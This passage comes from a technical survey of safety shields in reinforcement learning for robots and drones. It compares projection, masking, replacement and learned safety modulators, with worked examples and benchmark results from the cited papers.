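The arm never collided while the layer was on, whereas the agent without it learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. The agent could still earn high reward with the shield on, but whether it did depended on which actions it was trained on. Pham and colleagues think learning from executed actions alone failed because those actions were at first too different from what the policy would have proposed. Their learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), is an on-policy relative of PPO and relies on the two being similar. The most successful variant trained on the proposed actions, with a penalty for violating constraints, and then on the executed actions, with their full reward.

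They then moved the trained policies to a real arm. The unconstrained policy knocked over a balloon on its way to the target, and the constrained one went around it. In a final test, the arm learned a simpler task from scratch, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle. It trained for six hours without touching the cake. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although avoiding collisions still depends on accurate constraints and, for moving obstacles, on a camera that locates them correctly.

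### Danger more than one step ahead

A one-step prediction works best when the action changes the signal directly, as when the agent sets the ball's velocity. In a system with momentum, the action changes the velocity first and the position only later. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. In a step of 0.1 seconds it covers 2 metres, and full braking shortens that by only 4 centimetres, so when a collision is one step away, no available action can prevent it.

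The linear formula makes this worse because it has no term for changes that happen regardless of the action. If the action is zero, the predicted signal equals the current one, even when the car is coasting towards a wall. The sensitivity is also tiny, which makes the corrections large. With one action component, the correction is the predicted excess divided by the sensitivity, so an excess of 0.5 requires a change of 0.25 at a sensitivity of 2 and 25 at a sensitivity of 0.02. The correction can exceed what the motors or brakes can deliver, because the formula does not include their limits.

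Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that some systems have longer-term dangers, and they rely on a safety margin to deal with inertia. For the spaceship, a margin of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1 was enough. The car would need a margin of at least 25 metres to be safe at full speed. At 2 metres per second it can stop within 25 centimetres, but the same margin would still keep it 25 metres from the wall, so it could not reach any reward nearer the wall.

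*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves the signal by combining distance and approach speed in a safety index, and gives a rule for choosing the index's parameters so that a safe action always exists. In the simplest version of the index, ignoring small fixed margins, a car with a top speed of 20 metres per second would have to keep a distance of 2.5 seconds times its speed, which is 50 metres at full speed and 5 metres at 2 metres per second. The proof still assumes that only one obstacle is critical at a time. The method uses a simulator or other black-box model instead of a linear one, and tests candidate actions on it until it finds the edge of the safe set.

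Another remedy keeps the closed-form correction but replaces the signal with a longer prediction. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a group of safety critics to predict whether a four-legged robot would get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. The layer linearises this prediction around the proposed action and corrects the action much as before, except that the denominator gains a term for disagreement among the critics:

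λ = excess / (‖k‖² + uncertainty term).

If that term equals 4 in the one-dimensional example, the correction halves from 0.25 to 0.125. The layer therefore makes smaller corrections when its critics' estimates diverge, which could be a weakness in unfamiliar situations. To compensate, Ju and colleagues base the safety estimate on the most pessimistic critics.

Ju and colleagues disturbed a simulated robot with random pushes or noisy actions, on flat and uneven ground. Their method completed more episodes than plain PPO or PPO with a learned barrier function, and generally kept higher returns. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critics were harder to train and often too cautious, so the layer intervened more and returns were lower. They did not test the original safety layer, but their comparison of horizons suggests that looking further ahead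 helps only while the prediction remains reliable.

### When the linear model is wrong

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the original layer on 14 simulated tasks in which robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. It compared TRPO with and without the layer, with the cost limit set to zero. The layer reduced the final cost per episode in six tasks and increased it in eight.

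| Robot and obstacles | Reward without layer | Reward with layer | Cost without layer | Cost with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 2.61 | 2.56 | 3.48 | 1.53 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 2.61 | 2.53 | 0.53 | 10.04 |
| Four-legged ant, 8 hazards | 2.62 | 2.55 | 0.19 | 4.13 |
| Drone, 1 hazard | 2.38 | 2.43 | 0.31 | 0.004 |

Reward hardly changed. The largest loss across the 14 tasks was 0.14, or about 5 per cent, so anyone looking only at reward would have missed the layer's failures. Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to the linear model, which becomes inaccurate when the robot's dynamics are strongly nonlinear.

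The test also differed from the original in ways that may have hurt the layer. Unlike the distance to a wall, the hazard cost gives no advance warning, because it is zero until the robot enters a hazard. The training data came from an initial phase of ordinary TRPO rather than random actions, although the earlier experiments had shown that varied data matter. The figures are averages of only two training runs and can vary considerably. With one hazard, the layer raised the point robot's cost from 0.73 to 11.74, but in a similar task in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) it lowered the cost from 0.070 to 0.048. With four and eight hazards, the layer raised the cost in both comparisons.

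A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, combines several of these difficulties. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to follow a figure of eight under limits on position, velocity, tilt and rotation rate. They report that neither the safety layer nor constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each policy update to keep expected constraint violations within a set limit, converged on their tasks. They think this was probably because the tasks are high-dimensional and safety is difficult to ensure.

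One-step prediction probably contributed to the layer's failure. A change in rotor thrust affects the drone's rotation first, then its tilt, its horizontal velocity and finally its horizontal position, so it has almost no effect on that position within one step. Several limits can also apply at once. But constrained policy optimisation also failed, and it does not use one-step prediction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show that both methods were hard to apply to this drone, but they give no learning curves or settings for either, so the reason remains unclear.

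## Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions: a controlled comparison

A shielded agent may learn poorly because the shield's safe set is too small or because of how the shield handles actions outside that set. The safety layer and the logic-based shields differ in both respects, so comparing their results does not show which one is responsible. Krasowski and colleagues ran a benchmark (first posted in 2022, final version published in 2023) in which every shield uses the same set of safe states and only the treatment of unsafe actions varies.

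### Four treatments of one unsafe action

Suppose a robot can drive at speed 1, 2, 3 or 4, and only speed 4 is unsafe in its current state. Its policy proposes the four speeds with probabilities of 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent.

Random replacement picks uniformly among the safe speeds, so each safe speed gains a third of the 60 per cent. A backup controller always substitutes its own choice, here speed 1, and projection substitutes speed 3. Masking divides the probabilities of the safe speeds by their sum, 0.4.

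| Treatment | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Random replacement | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Backup controller | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Projection | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Masking | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Only masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among the safe speeds. But it has to check every action in every state, whereas a shield with a backup controller checks only the proposed one. Masking also requires changes to the learning algorithm. In Q-learning, the target must maximize over only the safe actions in the next state. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the update must use the masked probabilities, as *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) shows.

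Replacement and projection work in the same way for continuous actions, but a mask cannot go through an infinite list. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the whole action range onto the safe range:

ã = min_safe + (a − min) × (max_safe − min_safe) / (max − min).

If the robot's speed can vary from 0 to 4 and the safe range is 0 to 3, the mask reduces every proposed speed by a quarter. A proposal of 4 becomes 3, and a proposal of 2, which was already safe, becomes 1.5.

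When an action has several components, this mask restricts the agent to a box that fits inside the safe set. Suppose two components each range from 0 to 1 and their sum must not exceed 1. The safe set is then a triangle with an area of 0.5, and the largest box inside it has an area of 0.25. The agent loses half of its safe actions, including (0.9, 0), and any reward that depended on them.

### What the agent stores after a correction

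A corrected step involves two actions but only one outcome, so the designer must decide which action the agent should learn from. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options. Suppose driving at speeds 1, 2 and 3 gives expected returns of 2, 4 and 6, and the agent proposes speed 4.

If the agent stores the proposed action with the observed reward, the critic learns the return from proposing speed 4 while the shield is on. With projection that return is 6, the same as for speed 3, so the agent has no incentive to stop proposing speed 4. Random replacement gives a return of 4, the average of the three returns, and the backup controller gives 2. In both cases the agent would get a higher return by proposing speed 3, so it has an incentive to avoid unsafe proposals even without a penalty. But random replacement adds noise to learning, because the same proposal leads to different outcomes.

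The second option is to store the proposed action with a correction penalty, which works like the punishment in the water tank. With a penalty of 1, proposing speed 4 under projection is worth only 5.

If the agent stores the executed action, the critic learns correctly that speed 3 is worth 6, but nothing about speed 4. A neural network still estimates a value for speed 4, and if that estimate is too high, no stored experience corrects it. *RECREG* (2026) describes a related problem in a system that learns its shield and its task policy together. If the shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the policy can get stuck proposing them for their high reward, unless the designers add a corrective mechanism.

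The last option stores both: speed 4 with the penalty and speed 3 with its full reward. (The most successful variant on the robot arm with OptLayer was similar.)

With masking, it only makes sense to store the proposed action. In the rescaling example, the mask turns a proposed speed of 4 into an executed speed of 3. If the agent stored 3, the critic would be trained as if a proposal of 3 had led to the outcome, but the mask would turn that proposal into 2.25.

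On-policy algorithms need the proposed action for a mathematical reason. PPO builds on the policy gradient

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)],

where the advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s. The expectation E assumes that the policy itself drew the actions. With projection, the robot drives at speed 3 in 80 per cent of cases, although the policy proposes it in only 20 per cent. Storing executed actions would therefore give speed 3 four times its proper weight and speed 4 none, and the result would no longer be the gradient of the policy's return.

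Off-policy algorithms do not make this assumption. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, without distinguishing between algorithms, that the critic learn from the executed action as well as the proposed one. The benchmark supports this advice for some off-policy algorithms, but not for PPO.

### Results on a simulated drone

In the main task, a simulated drone had to hover at a target point despite random disturbances. It could move only in a vertical plane, so it had six state variables and two control inputs. The other task was to balance a pendulum. For each task, Krasowski and colleagues computed an invariant set before training, and the shield accepted only actions that kept the system inside that set under any disturbance in the assumed range.

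The comparison covered five kinds of agent, with ten runs per configuration: PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, TD3, a deep Q-network (DQN), and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is an off-policy method whose policy is deliberately random. Training on the drone lasted 200,000 steps. The rewards below come from trained policies and lie between −1 and 0, and values near 0 mean the drone stayed close to its target. All these agents stored the action they proposed in their training data, with no penalty added to the reward.

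| Algorithm | Reward, random replacement | Interventions | Reward, projection | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% |
| DQN | −0.05 | 0% | −0.09 | 12% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% |
| SAC | −0.15 | 5% | −0.20 | 52% |

No shielded agent violated the safety constraints. Random replacement earned more reward than projection with four of the five algorithms and intervened less often with all five. Its lower intervention rates are consistent with the speed example, where projection is the only method that gives the agent no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the underlying effect action aliasing, because different unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and earn the same reward.

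With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the shield needed a fallback. Moving actions to the edge of the safe set tended to leave fewer safe actions at the next step, and very few after several unsafe proposals in a row. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection only to engineers who already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller.

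Masking gave mixed results. Its reward was −0.16 with TD3, higher than with any form of replacement or projection, but only −0.43 with continuous PPO. Masking is easier to implement for discrete actions, but its rewards there, −0.25 with PPO and −0.15 with DQN, were still lower than those with random replacement.

The choice of stored action mattered much more for PPO than for TD3:

| Algorithm and shield | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
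|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete, random replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| PPO, discrete, projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| TD3, random replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

When discrete PPO learned from executed actions, the shield still had to correct 82 per cent of actions with random replacement and 74 per cent with projection. PPO with projection and executed actions also did poorly on the pendulum. It earned −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones, whereas nearly all combinations earned between −0.06 and −0.15. With the off-policy algorithms, however, storing the executed action slightly improved projection on the drone.

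A constant penalty for corrected actions was often sufficient to reduce interventions. It reduced them from 46 to 2 per cent for discrete PPO with projection, and from 41 to 1 per cent with the backup controller, where it also raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend training on the proposed action with a penalty by default, and on the executed action only for off-policy methods. They warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning of the penalty, which a later drone experiment examines in detail.

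The ranking is less certain than it appears from the averages. The standard deviation for discrete PPO was as high as 0.16, so some of the differences between its shields could be due to chance. For TD3 it was at most 0.06 in these configurations, but the differences were also smaller. Neither task has more than two control inputs.

The benchmark is also a weak test of how much reward an agent must give up to be safe, because hovering at the target is both safe and rewarding. Discrete PPO without a shield earned −0.11 with no violations after training, and the best shielded version earned the same. The weaker combinations therefore lost reward mostly in learning (J_shield − J_learned), apart from any reward that the box-shaped mask may have put out of reach. Without a shield, the three continuous agents earned between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent, so shielding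 improved them greatly.

### Masks that fit the safe set

The box-shaped mask was an obvious weakness of the benchmark. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces three masks for other convex sets.

The ray mask moves each proposal towards the centre c of the safe set:

ã = c + (d_safe / d_all) × (a − c).

Here d_safe and d_all are the distances from the centre c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the safe set and the full action range. If they are 2 and 4, a proposed action at a distance of 3 from c moves to a distance of 1.5.

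The generator mask requires a zonotope, a symmetric shape built by adding line segments. The policy outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each segment, and a matrix multiplication turns these numbers into a safe action.

The distributional mask is closest to discrete masking. It cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the safe set and rescales the rest.

Stolz and colleagues compared these masks with random replacement and with no shield, using PPO and ten training runs per configuration. In the first task, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the next two, a drone had to hover, first in two dimensions and then in three. In the last, a two-legged robot had to walk under a limit on total motor power, and exceeding it ended the episode.

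| Method | Goal and obstacle | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – |

These results change the benchmark's ranking, at least for PPO. Masking and replacement performed about equally well on the drones, but masking was far better on the other two tasks, although returns varied widely between runs. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking does better when a large enough share of all actions is safe. That share was 70 per cent in the obstacle task and 25 to 28 per cent for the drones. The walking robot does not fit this explanation, since masking was far better even though only about 8 per cent of the robot's actions met the power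 limit. However, this limit was the same in every state, which may have made learning with the mask easier.

The walking task also gives a rough idea of how much reward the limit itself took away. An ordinary PPO agent that could exceed the limit earned slightly more reward than the agent with the ray mask, and did so by using forbidden actions almost all the time.

The masks differed more clearly in computing time. On the walking robot, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as unshielded PPO, random replacement 2.5 times and the ray mask 2.7 times. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that task.

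The ray mask has the drawback of changing safe proposals too. In the example above, a safe proposal at a distance of 1 from the centre moves to 0.5. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) proposes a curved version that moves it only to 0.96, while a proposal at 3 ends up at 1.88, just inside the edge.

The distributional mask's more basic flaw was that it drew actions from the truncated distribution but updated the policy with the original distribution's probabilities. In the speed example, the update would give speed 3 a probability of 20 per cent when the masked policy selects it half the time. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) corrected the probabilities and tested PPO and SAC on two obstacle tasks and a 2D drone. Both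 algorithms struggled or failed on the obstacle tasks with the original probabilities but learned with the corrected ones. In one exception, on the drone, PPO did slightly better with the original probabilities than with approximate corrections for a many-sided safe set.

That experiment did not include replacement or projection, so it shows how to make truncation work but not how it compares with them. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the older benchmark to support the view that replacement performs best.

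## What projection does to Q-values and gradients

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, projection usually earned less reward than random replacement. One reason is that projection interferes with what the agent learns about its actions. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that even an agent with accurate Q-values can act suboptimally once a shield projects its choices.

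Suppose an action has two components, x and y, which must both lie between −1 and 1, and its Q-value is

Q(x, y) = −(x − 2)² − (x − 2)y − y².

The unsafe action (2, 0) has the highest value, 0. Projection replaces it with the nearest safe action, (1, 0), which has a value of −1, but (1, 0.5) is also safe and has a higher value, −0.75. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value instead of projecting. In actor-critic methods, a separate network chooses the action, so that network's update must account for the projection.

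### Two designs for the same shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to include the projection in training. One design treats the shield as part of the environment. The learner has no information about the projection, and its critic estimates Q(s, a), the return from proposing action a. The other treats the shield as part of the policy, as in OptLayer. Its critic estimates Q(s, ã), the return from executing the projected action ã, and never has to evaluate an unsafe action, but the learner has to project the next action whenever it computes a target for the critic.

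The designs differ most in how they update the actor. For a deterministic policy such as TD3's, with network weights θ, the gradients are

shield in the environment: ∇θ J = E[∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a)]

shield in the policy: ∇θ J = E[∇θ π(s) · ∇a ã · ∇ã Q(s, ã)].

The extra factor ∇a ã is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that shows how each component of the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly.

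Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal value. In both, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the projection maps it to the executed action, and that action leads to a reward and a next state. The designs differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. Every policy in one design therefore has a counterpart in the other that earns the same return. This means the best return behind the shield, J_shield, is the same in both, so any difference in reward between them must come from learning (J_shield − J_learned).

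With some algorithms, even the learning is identical. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) has a random policy and a critic that estimates only V(s), the expected return from state s. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and uses a weighted sum of this and later values of δ to adjust the probability of the proposed action. Suppose the agent proposes 3, the shield executes 1, and the reward is 2. With γ = 0.9, V(s) = 5 and V(s′) = 4, δ is 2 + 3.6 − 5 = 0.6. The formula contains neither the proposed nor the executed action, so the result is 0.6 in both designs. Two agents that start with the same weights and settings therefore receive the same updates throughout training.

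This equivalence depends on a result from Gros and colleagues, who show that the gradient is still unbiased if the learner uses the probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed one. The result is needed because projection moves many proposed actions to the same points on the boundary of the safe set, so the executed action no longer has an ordinary probability density. The equivalence proof does not cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient further.

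### A critic with no slope

The designs do differ when the policy is deterministic and the critic evaluates actions. Suppose an action has one component, values up to 1 are safe, and executing 1 gives a return of 5. If the agent proposes 1.2 or 3, the shield executes 1. This action aliasing gives both proposals a Q-value of 5. With the shield in the environment, an accurate critic has zero slope above 1. Even if the best safe action is 0.5, with a return of 6, an actor that proposes 3 gets no signal to lower its proposal.

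If the best safe action is 1, the flat region does no harm, because the shield already executes that action. Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both situations by training a critic for a single state and then updating a policy 50 times. In a drone-balancing task, where the best action was inside the safe set, the proposals stayed unsafe and the projected action was still suboptimal. In a navigation task, where the best safe action was on the boundary, the proposals also stayed unsafe, but the shield projected the final proposals onto the best safe action.

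Aliasing can do less harm with an imperfect critic than with a perfect one. Suppose the true values of proposing actions 0.8, 1 and 1.2 are 5.4, 5 and 5. A critic that fits a straight line to these points has a slope of −1 everywhere, including at 1.2, where the true slope is zero. The actor therefore lowers its proposal and reaches the safe set. Neural networks smooth sharp bends in a similar way.

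*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) warns that, under aliasing, approximation errors can also lead actor-critic methods to overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the shield has corrected. Its method trains the policy only on executed actions and never searches for the highest Q-value among arbitrary proposals.

Smoothing does not always prevent the problem either. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC to balance a pole on a moving cart with the shield in the environment. Four of ten runs never learned and had returns between 8 and 32, while the others had returns of about 136. In one of the failed runs, the shield mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. If the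 shield merges so many actions early in training, the critic learns to value all actions equally, so the actor has no gradient to follow.

### A gradient with a missing direction

When the shield is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, so it is not flat. Instead, the gradient loses information when it passes through the shield's Jacobian. In the earlier safe set, x and y must lie between −1 and 1, so the shield changes a proposal of (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). A small change in the proposed x does not affect the executed action, while a small change in y carries over in full, so the Jacobian has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). This matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that it removes at least one direction from any gradient that passes through it.

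Suppose the critic's slope at (1, 0.5) is (−2, 0.3), so reducing x would raise the return quickly. Multiplying this slope by the Jacobian gives (0, 0.3), so the actor adjusts only y. If the proposal is (3, 2), the shield executes the corner (1, 1), where the Jacobian is zero and the actor receives no gradient. Walter and colleagues point out that projection can leave the optimisation stuck indefinitely in this way. The ray mask from the previous section avoids this problem because it maps proposals at different distances to different safe actions.

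For a safe set with flat sides, Gros and colleagues give the Jacobian as

M = NNᵀ,

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along which the executed action can still move without leaving the boundary. In the example, N is the single column (0, 1). The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues has the same property. Differentiating its closed-form correction gives I − kkᵀ/‖k‖², where I is the identity matrix and k the sensitivity. For k = (2, 1), the rows are (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). The second row is −2 times the first, so one direction is missing here too.

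Gros and colleagues show that leaving out the Jacobian and passing the critic's slope straight to the actor generally biases the gradient. If the slope at (1, 0.5) were (2, 0.3), the actor would mostly raise x, which is already above its limit, so the executed x would not change.

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured the effect of this shortcut on a simulated four-legged robot navigating around obstacles. They trained SAC with the shield in the policy, using either the exact Jacobian or the identity matrix. The shield corrected actions in the same way in both versions. For this robot, the exact Jacobian worked much better, even though it has a missing direction. In the test environment that differed most from the training maps, the robot succeeded in 61.4 per cent of episodes with the exact Jacobian and 6.2 per cent with the identity matrix.

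*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) identified the loss of gradient as a general problem for projection layers. Its simplest example is an action that must not be negative. Projection replaces every negative output with zero, so the gradient is zero for those outputs, as in a rectified linear unit.

They also measured the problem in a simulated bike-sharing system, where the agent distributed 150 bikes among five stations with room for 35 each. DDPG with OptLayer learned almost nothing. The gradients were mostly close to zero with respect to the actions before the projection layer but never zero with respect to the actions after it, which is direct evidence that the projection caused the failure.

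Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection by giving the actor a safe target. For the same executed action (1, 0.5) and slope (−2, 0.3), their algorithm finds the safe action farthest in the direction of the slope, (−1, 1), and moves part of the way towards it. A step of 10 per cent, for example, gives the target (0.8, 0.55). The actor then learns to output this target by ordinary regression, so its proposal moves towards the interior of the safe set.

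On a simulated running robot with a limit on total power, this method reached a return of 6,513, compared with 2,747 for DDPG with plain projection, 3,065 for DDPG with projection and a correction penalty, and 1,399 for OptLayer, all averaged over five training runs. Only 3 per cent of the actions it proposed broke the power limit, so it depended little on the projection.

### Three remedies

The remedies that Markgraf and colleagues compare keep the projection but give the actor an additional reason to propose safe actions. With the shield in the environment, the usual remedy is a correction penalty:

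h = w‖a − ã‖².

With w = 1 and a limit of 1, a proposal of 1.2 incurs a penalty of 0.04 and a proposal of 3 incurs a penalty of 4. Ignoring later penalties, the first proposal's Q-value falls from 5 to 4.96 and the second's from 5 to 1. The penalty's slope is 2(a − 1), which is 0.4 at the first proposal and 4 at the second, and it pushes both proposals towards the safe set. A constant penalty would lower both Q-values equally and have zero slope. This may be why proportional penalties often did better than constant ones in earlier work that Markgraf and colleagues cite.

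When the shield is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the missing gradient, because the critic's gradient still passes through the projection's rank-deficient Jacobian. Some researchers therefore add the squared distance between the proposed and projected actions directly to the actor's loss. The gradient of this per-sample term bypasses the projection, but the term accounts only for the current correction. It is also zero at the boundary, so it cannot push a proposal further into the safe set.

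As a remedy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates the discounted sum of current and future penalties for a proposed action. The actor's update backpropagates the task critic's gradient through the projection and subtracts the penalty critic's gradient at the proposed action.

Suppose action A needs no correction now but leads to a penalty of 1 at each of the next two steps, while action B incurs a penalty of 0.25 now and none later. With γ = 0.9, the penalty critic assigns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 to A and 0.25 to B, so it favours B, whereas the per-sample loss favours A because it is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. The penalty critic can also guide the policy into the interior of the safe set, because it assigns different values to safe actions that lead to different later penalties. With this remedy, the agent again has the same goal as one with a reward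 penalty and the shield in the environment.

In the cart-pole experiment, a reward penalty of weight 0.3, scaled to the size of the action range, fixed all four failed runs. Their returns rose to between 134 and 137, with no violations. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partially.

Kushwaha and Biron also tested a mixed design, which trains the critic on executed actions but updates the actor using the critic's values for proposed actions. Even with the penalty, one run in ten failed.

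### Results on four simulated tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs and remedies with TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to balance a pendulum, and in another it had to keep a quadrotor that moved only in a vertical plane at a target point. In both tasks the target lay at the centre of the safe set. In the navigation task, at least one obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the best route passed close to danger. In the energy task, the agent controlled a building's battery and heat pump. It had to keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 degrees and earned more reward for staying near a set temperature and spending less on electricity.

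Each configuration was trained seven times, and every policy was evaluated on ten random seeds. Each remedy was tested with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the table gives the average returns for TD3 with the best weight for each. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
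|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the shield in the policy gave clearly lower returns on every task except the pendulum. Several of these runs on the other three tasks failed to converge, while the runs with the shield in the environment converged. This fits the theory, since the Jacobian always removes a direction, while a learned critic is only approximately flat. But the failed cart-pole runs show that training can also fail with the shield in the environment.

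Both remedies for the policy design raised its returns on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better where good performance and safety went together, and the per-sample loss did better in navigation, where the best safe action usually lay on the boundary. Choosing the best of four weights after the fact inflates the results of all the remedies. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations from about 6 to 17 for the quadrotor. Still, in the statistical tests, at least one improved version of the policy design always matched or beat the environment design with a reward penalty.

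The reward penalty reduced TD3's return on two tasks. On the pendulum, the agent without a penalty already needed almost no interventions by the end of training. Adding a penalty with a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the energy task, a weight of 1 reduced interventions from 17 per episode to none, but also lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. The agents no longer relied on the shield, probably because they had become more cautious than the task required.

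With A2C, the two designs gave identical results when neither had a remedy, as the theory predicts. The effect of the remedies depended strongly on the task:

- On the pendulum, A2C without a remedy earned −177.1 and needed 170 interventions per episode. The best reward penalty raised the return to −24.6, and the per-sample loss raised it to −7.1.
- On the quadrotor, the reward penalty raised the return from −66.1 to −50.3.
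- In navigation, every remedy lowered the return. With a reward penalty of weight 2, it fell from −19.5 to −56.1, and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode.
- In the energy task, the reward penalty brought a small gain, from −14.1 to −13.4.

Markgraf and colleagues attribute the navigation result to the difficulty of weighing safety against progress towards the goal, and to A2C's strong performance without a remedy. A penalty meant to reduce interventions can therefore increase them if its weight is wrong.

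Placing the shield in the policy also made training slower. Compared with the environment design, TD3 took 3.6 times as long in navigation, 6 times on the pendulum, and about 12 times on the quadrotor and the energy task. The extra time goes into differentiating the solution of the projection problem. The slowdown was smallest in navigation, where the shield only has to find the nearest point in a known set of safe actions. The projection problem is larger in the other tasks because the shield has to ensure that all possible next states fit inside an invariant set.

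Because of this drawback, Markgraf and colleagues recommend the plain environment design as a baseline, especially where a suitable penalty weight is hard to find. In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) had also found a simple baseline surprisingly effective.

Newer shields can take much less computation to differentiate. Cinun and Hu combine thousands of safety conditions into one smooth condition, which gives the projection and its Jacobian in closed form. Their shield took 2.5 milliseconds for either a single action or a batch of 100, while solving the full problem took 30.5 milliseconds for a single action and 2.5 seconds for the batch.

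Their results also show that a correction penalty does not always help when the actor has the exact Jacobian. Removing the penalty lowered the robot's success rate from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent in the environment most similar to the training maps, but raised it from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent in the least similar one.

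## A learned safety modulator on a hovering drone

Projection, replacement and masking all need a test that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and engineers usually derive that test from a model. A safety modulator replaces the test with a second neural network, which learns from experience how to correct the task policy's actions. In *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained one in simulation for a drone that had to hover without tilting or turning too far, and tested it on a real drone. They also used a different kind of critic, intended to reduce overestimation. They reported that the agent stayed within its cost budget and earned more reward than an agent trained without constraints.

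### One network proposes and another corrects

The method, called SMAC, builds on the off-policy algorithm SAC. In state s, the task policy proposes an action a. The modulator receives both s and a and outputs a correction Δ, and the drone executes

ã = clip(a + Δ, −a_max, a_max),

where clip moves any component outside the action range to the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, a proposal of 0.9 with a correction of −0.3 becomes 0.6, while a correction of 0.3 gives 1. (As with projection, no gradient passes through a clipped component.)

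An ordinary critic, Q(s, ã), and a safety critic, Q_c(s, ã), evaluate the executed action. The task policy and the modulator then have different objectives:

task policy: maximise E[Q(s, ã)]

modulator: maximise E[−½‖ã − a‖² − λQ_c(s, ã)].

The task policy is trained on reward without regard to cost. The modulator is trained to lower cost while changing the proposed action as little as possible, which is the only way its training accounts for reward. Because both networks influence the executed action, Qi and colleagues block part of the gradient in each update, so that the reward objective changes only the task policy's weights and the cost objective changes only the modulator's. Without this separation, the reward objective would also train the modulator to allow dangerous but rewarding actions.

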